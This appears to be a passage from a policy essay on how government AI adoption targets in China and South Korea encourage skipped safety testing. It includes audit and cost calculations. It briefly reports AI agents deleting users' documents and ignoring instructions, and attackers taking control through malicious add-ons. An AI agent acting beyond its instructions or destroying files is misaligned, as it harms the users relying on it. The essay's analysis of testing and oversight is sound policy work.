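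A hospital that published nothing may still have tested its model. The reviewers doubt that many hospitals tested thoroughly, because little time passed between release and installation. They didn't measure harm to patients, and they note that doctors may not fully use an installed model. The review is therefore good evidence of poor reporting and moderate evidence of skipped testing, but it provides no evidence on whether patients were injured.

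The reviewers attribute the rush to DeepSeek's low cost and to hospitals' fear of looking backward on social media, rather than to a target. The dates support them, since the State Council didn't announce its goal of 70% penetration until August 2025. The Wire China attributes more of the rush to official policy, including a 2024 health commission document that listed more than 80 uses for AI. That list, however, set no numerical goal or deadline.

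In late 2025 the authorities added a health target, calling for all primary care providers to adopt AI diagnostic tools by 2030. This target deserves more scrutiny than the rush in the top hospitals, because village clinics have far fewer people who could test such a tool or notice its mistakes.

### AI agents with local subsidies

OpenClaw can act on a user's computer, such as by sending emails or moving files, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone notices them. By mid-March 2026, China had 85,000 active copies, compared with 48,900 in the United States, according to *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an article from the American think tank CFR.

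Local governments encouraged this. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed subsidies and financing of up to 10 million yuan for companies that built notable OpenClaw applications, and a district of Wuxi offered up to 5 million. Both districts presented their measures as part of "AI plus" action plans, Baptista reported for Reuters. The same week, the national cyber emergency team warned that attackers could take full control of the software. It cited actual cases of operating errors and malicious add-ons, according to Caixin's *China Cyber Agency Warns of Risks in OpenClaw AI* (2026). Users also complained of agents that deleted documents or did not follow instructions.

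The Wuxi district's draft addressed safety by requiring cloud companies to block OpenClaw from sensitive data. District officials wanted both growth and protection, and nothing published so far shows that they dropped a safety rule to get more agents running.

In KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*, an official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that cities were following a trend, and that officials had to talk about AI constantly because "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". This fits Sheehan's account of why officials start AI projects. The consultancy Sinolytics adds in *China's OpenClaw push* that high-tech zones now compete on how many agents are active and how much computing they use. Those measures would be easy to game, because an agent that runs without doing anything useful adds to both totals.

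National rules for AI agents from May 2026 have the clearest link to the 70% target. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that Caixin and the lawyer Wang Xinrui both interpret the rules as a way to advance that target. But the rules also add safeguards. Users must keep the final say over what agents do, and regulators are to decide which uses to allow in sensitive sectors and can require tests and recalls. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which translates the rules, describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

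The OpenClaw craze faded quickly. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that by September the United States had more copies of OpenClaw running than China. But use of agents in general kept growing. In one Chinese survey, the share of firms using them rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). A government researcher told Xinhua that data leaks and unauthorised actions were still holding back large-scale deployment, which suggests that many firms are waiting instead of taking the risk.

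### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's AI textbooks are a better-documented case of an AI rollout hurried by a target date. In January 2023, the country's education ministry announced that schools would begin using the textbooks in 2025. It planned to reach all schools by 2028, according to the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*.

The state audit board later found that the ministry had gone ahead without a pilot. It had also issued key technical specifications about four months after the development guidelines, so publishers had to redesign their systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program*. Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme, compared the schedule with that of printed textbooks, as Scroll.in reports:

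| Stage | Printed textbooks | AI textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months |
| Review | 9 months | 3 months |
| Preparation | 6 months | 3 months |

Software may need a different schedule from printed textbooks, and Kang had a reason to choose an unflattering comparison. But the audit board had no such stake, and a pilot is a specific, dated step, so its omission can be checked. The harm was mostly wasted money and confusion. Auditors found that in the schools that chose the AI textbooks, 60% of students had never logged in, and only 8.1% met the standard of more than ten days' use. In August 2025 the legislature removed the products' status as official textbooks.

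### What to count, and who can stop a rollout

A ministry can discourage safety shortcuts by counting only uses that have passed an independent check. This requires testers and time. If a tester needs two days per clinic and works 200 days a year, checking 700 clinics would take seven testers a year. That is manageable, but a hospital system that recommends drugs would take much longer to test and might need testing again after a major update.

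Companies may also build products to pass the check, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes, so testers should keep their questions secret and change them. An outside test may cost more than it is worth for a tool that drafts routine letters. China's agent rules make a similar distinction by relying partly on self-assessment for office work and entertainment.

Someone outside the deploying ministry should also be able to stop the rollout. In the American reactor pilot, reviewers answered to the official who had promised the result. China's agent rules are somewhat better because they involve the regulators of each sensitive sector, but the planning agency in charge of AI Plus was one of the three bodies that wrote them.

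An outside regulator can be too cautious, since people will blame it for an accident but seldom thank it for a tool that works. The government could let the regulator halt a rollout immediately for 30 days, but require it to publish its evidence to extend the halt. This would protect patients during an emergency and make it harder for the regulator to block a good tool indefinitely.

### Thresholds, revisions and definitions

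A ministry can avoid threshold effects by paying a fixed sum for each clinic that passes the check, but it will also pay for clinics that would have adopted the tool anyway. At 10,000 yuan per clinic, 500 such clinics would cost it 5 million yuan.

Even a gradual reward can encourage people to sign up for something they don't intend to use. According to Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?*, South Korea's education ministry said it would consider adoption rates for AI textbooks when assigning "digital tutors" to regional offices. The ministry reasonably argued that schools with the textbooks needed more help, but the policy also gave schools that wanted an extra member of staff a reason to choose them.

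Governments should be willing to revise a target when they get new evidence. According to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), South Korea responded to feedback by dropping AI textbooks for Korean and home economics and delaying those for social studies and science until 2027. In January 2025 the education ministry also let schools decide for themselves whether to use the textbooks that year. Revisions can hurt companies that invested because of the target, and one textbook publisher sued over the ministry's change. A government can make revisions fairer by announcing in advance what would trigger them, such as serious faults in more than 5% of inspected clinics. Without triggers set in advance, officials may lower a target just because they are about to miss it.

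Publishing a definition of what the target measures takes much less work. Outsiders can't use Xinhua's figure of over 80% AI penetration in China's key industries without knowing what counts as penetration. In South Korea, 37% of schools had adopted the AI textbooks in the first semester of 2025. If only 8.1% of students in those schools used them for more than ten days, and the schools were of average size, about 3% of all students used them that much. A minister who had promised "adoption" could have reported either 37% or 3%.

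Publishing a definition shows people exactly what to game. That is a reason to inspect the results rather than keep the definition vague, since officials can inflate a vaguely defined figure without gaming anything. A published definition may also go out of date as the technology changes, which the ministry can handle by reporting the old and new measures side by side for a year.

### A warning against career-ending penalties

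A government might consider ending an official's career after a serious AI accident. China has tried something similar with workplace accidents. In *Remedy or Retreat?* (2025), summarised by SCCEI, Chen, He and colleagues studied 276 Chinese cities from 2015 to 2022. They compared what local governments did in the 28 days before and after accidents that killed at least three people.

Before 2018, such an accident hurt an official's chances of promotion but didn't end them, and officials tried to make up for it. New company registrations rose by about 9.7% and environmental penalties by 2.8%. The new companies had less capital on average, which suggests that officials padded the number by approving marginal applications. But the environmental work did reduce sulphur dioxide emissions from monitored firms. The response was strongest among younger mayors, who had the most to gain from promotion.

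In 2018 most provinces adopted a "one-vote veto", under which a major accident automatically disqualified an official from promotion. After that, neither registrations nor environmental penalties changed significantly following an accident. These findings suggest that officials stopped making an extra effort after an accident. They don't show that officials worked less than they had before it, so they don't support SCCEI's description of officials as "lying flat", or abandoning effort in all their work.

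Major accidents fell sharply in the years after the reform, so the veto may have saved many lives. The veto can't explain the whole drop, because pandemic restrictions also reduced activity in those years and officials had more reason to hide accidents. Wu, Feng and Ma found in *The Role of Career Incentives in Environmental Regulation* that an environmental veto significantly reduced industrial sulphur dioxide in Chinese cities, but slowed growth somewhat. Vetoes can therefore work, at least where an outsider can measure the harm.

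AI errors are much easier to hide than a collapsed mine. An official whose career would end over one bad diagnosis has a strong reason to conceal it and little career reason to fix the system. The official might also refuse useful tools. It would be better to make the penalty for concealing an accident much heavier than the penalty for having one, and to let officials repair their careers by reporting and fixing the problem.

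### Does slow deployment cost lives?

The case for deploying AI quickly is strongest where medical care is poor. The Wire China cites a 2020 study in which as few as one in five Chinese village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. In another study, Baidu's Ernie Bot was right 77% of the time on unstable angina and asthma, compared with 25% for physicians in a small city in Henan. If these rates held in practice, Ernie Bot would correctly diagnose 52 more of every 100 such patients than the physicians would. Ernie Bot also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed inappropriate drugs at high rates, but so did many Chinese physicians.

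Whether a safety check is worth the wait depends on how long it takes and how often it finds a fault. Suppose a working tool prevents two serious errors a month at each clinic. In one clinic out of ten, a faulty installation instead causes three a month, and nobody notices for a year. If every clinic starts immediately, the average number of errors prevented per clinic in that year is

0.9 × 2 × 12 − 0.1 × 3 × 12 = 18

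If a check takes m months and keeps every faulty installation out of use, the average is

0.9 × 2 × (12 − m)

The two are equal when m is 2, so a check prevents more errors than starting at once only if it takes less than two months. If only one installation in 50 is faulty, that limit falls to about 11 days.

People who object to slow deployment are right when the checks are slow or the tools rarely fail. Their argument supports hiring more testers and starting with the clinics whose patients have the most to gain, but it is a poor reason to skip checks on untried tools, because nobody yet knows whether the fault rate is one in ten or one in 50. A short trial in a few clinics would provide a first estimate while the others prepared.

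Another of Wong's arguments for caution is that a tragic accident could destroy trust and set back medical AI "by years, if not a decade". This is possible, but China's pauses after the Wenzhou collision and the robotaxi failure in Wuhan were both short, so direct harm to patients is a better reason to test.

### Auditing 1,000 clinics

Suppose a ministry wants 700 of its 1,000 clinics to use an AI diagnostic tool by the end of the year, and 720 report that they do. An auditor picks 100 of the 720 at random and visits them without warning. The auditor finds that 15 aren't using the tool, 25 are using it but never did a local safety test, and 60 are using it and have done the test.

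The auditor can apply these shares to all 720 clinics. The last column shows the 95% confidence range, which allows for chance in picking the sample.

| What the auditor found | In the sample | Estimate for all 720 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the tool, with a local safety test | 60 | 432 | 363 to 501 |
| Using the tool, without a test | 25 | 180 | 119 to 241 |
| Not using the tool | 15 | 108 | 58 to 158 |

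For tested use, the calculation is

720 × (0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100)) ≈ 432 ± 69

or roughly 360 to 500. This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the auditor visited a large part of the whole group. Correcting for that reduces the margin from 69 to about 64. Visiting 250 clinics would reduce it to about 35.

Of the clinics that reported using the tool, an estimated 612 really use it, tested or not, with a range of 562 to 662. Those clinics alone almost certainly fall short of the ministry's target of 700. The ministry could still have reached 700 if 88 of the 280 other clinics were using the tool without reporting it. That is unlikely, but staff sometimes use software their managers don't know about, so the auditor should visit some of those clinics too.

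The audit doesn't show that the target caused the missing tests. To show that, the auditor would need to know when each clinic started using the tool. If most of the untested clinics started in December and most of the tested ones in spring, the deadline is a likely cause. If the untested clinics are spread evenly over the year, they may never have had the staff to do the test. A clinic that isn't using the tool isn't necessarily lying, since it may have tried the tool and given up. Usage logs can help distinguish these cases if the definition of use includes a minimum, such as the ten days Korean auditors applied.

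The sample size also determines how harsh the penalties must be. Suppose a clinic gets 10,000 yuan for a false report and, if caught, must return it and pay a fine. If inspectors visit 100 of the 720 clinics, the fine must exceed 62,000 yuan to make lying unprofitable on average. If they visit 250, a fine just above 18,800 yuan is enough. A ministry that spends more on inspectors can therefore impose less severe penalties.

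The most urgent finding is that an estimated 180 clinics are using an untested tool on patients. The auditor knows the names of only 25, so the ministry should ask all 720 clinics for their test records and suspend diagnostic use wherever there are none. It should publicly report about 432 tested clinics until more pass. If all 180 pass, the figure will rise to about 612 without any new installations.
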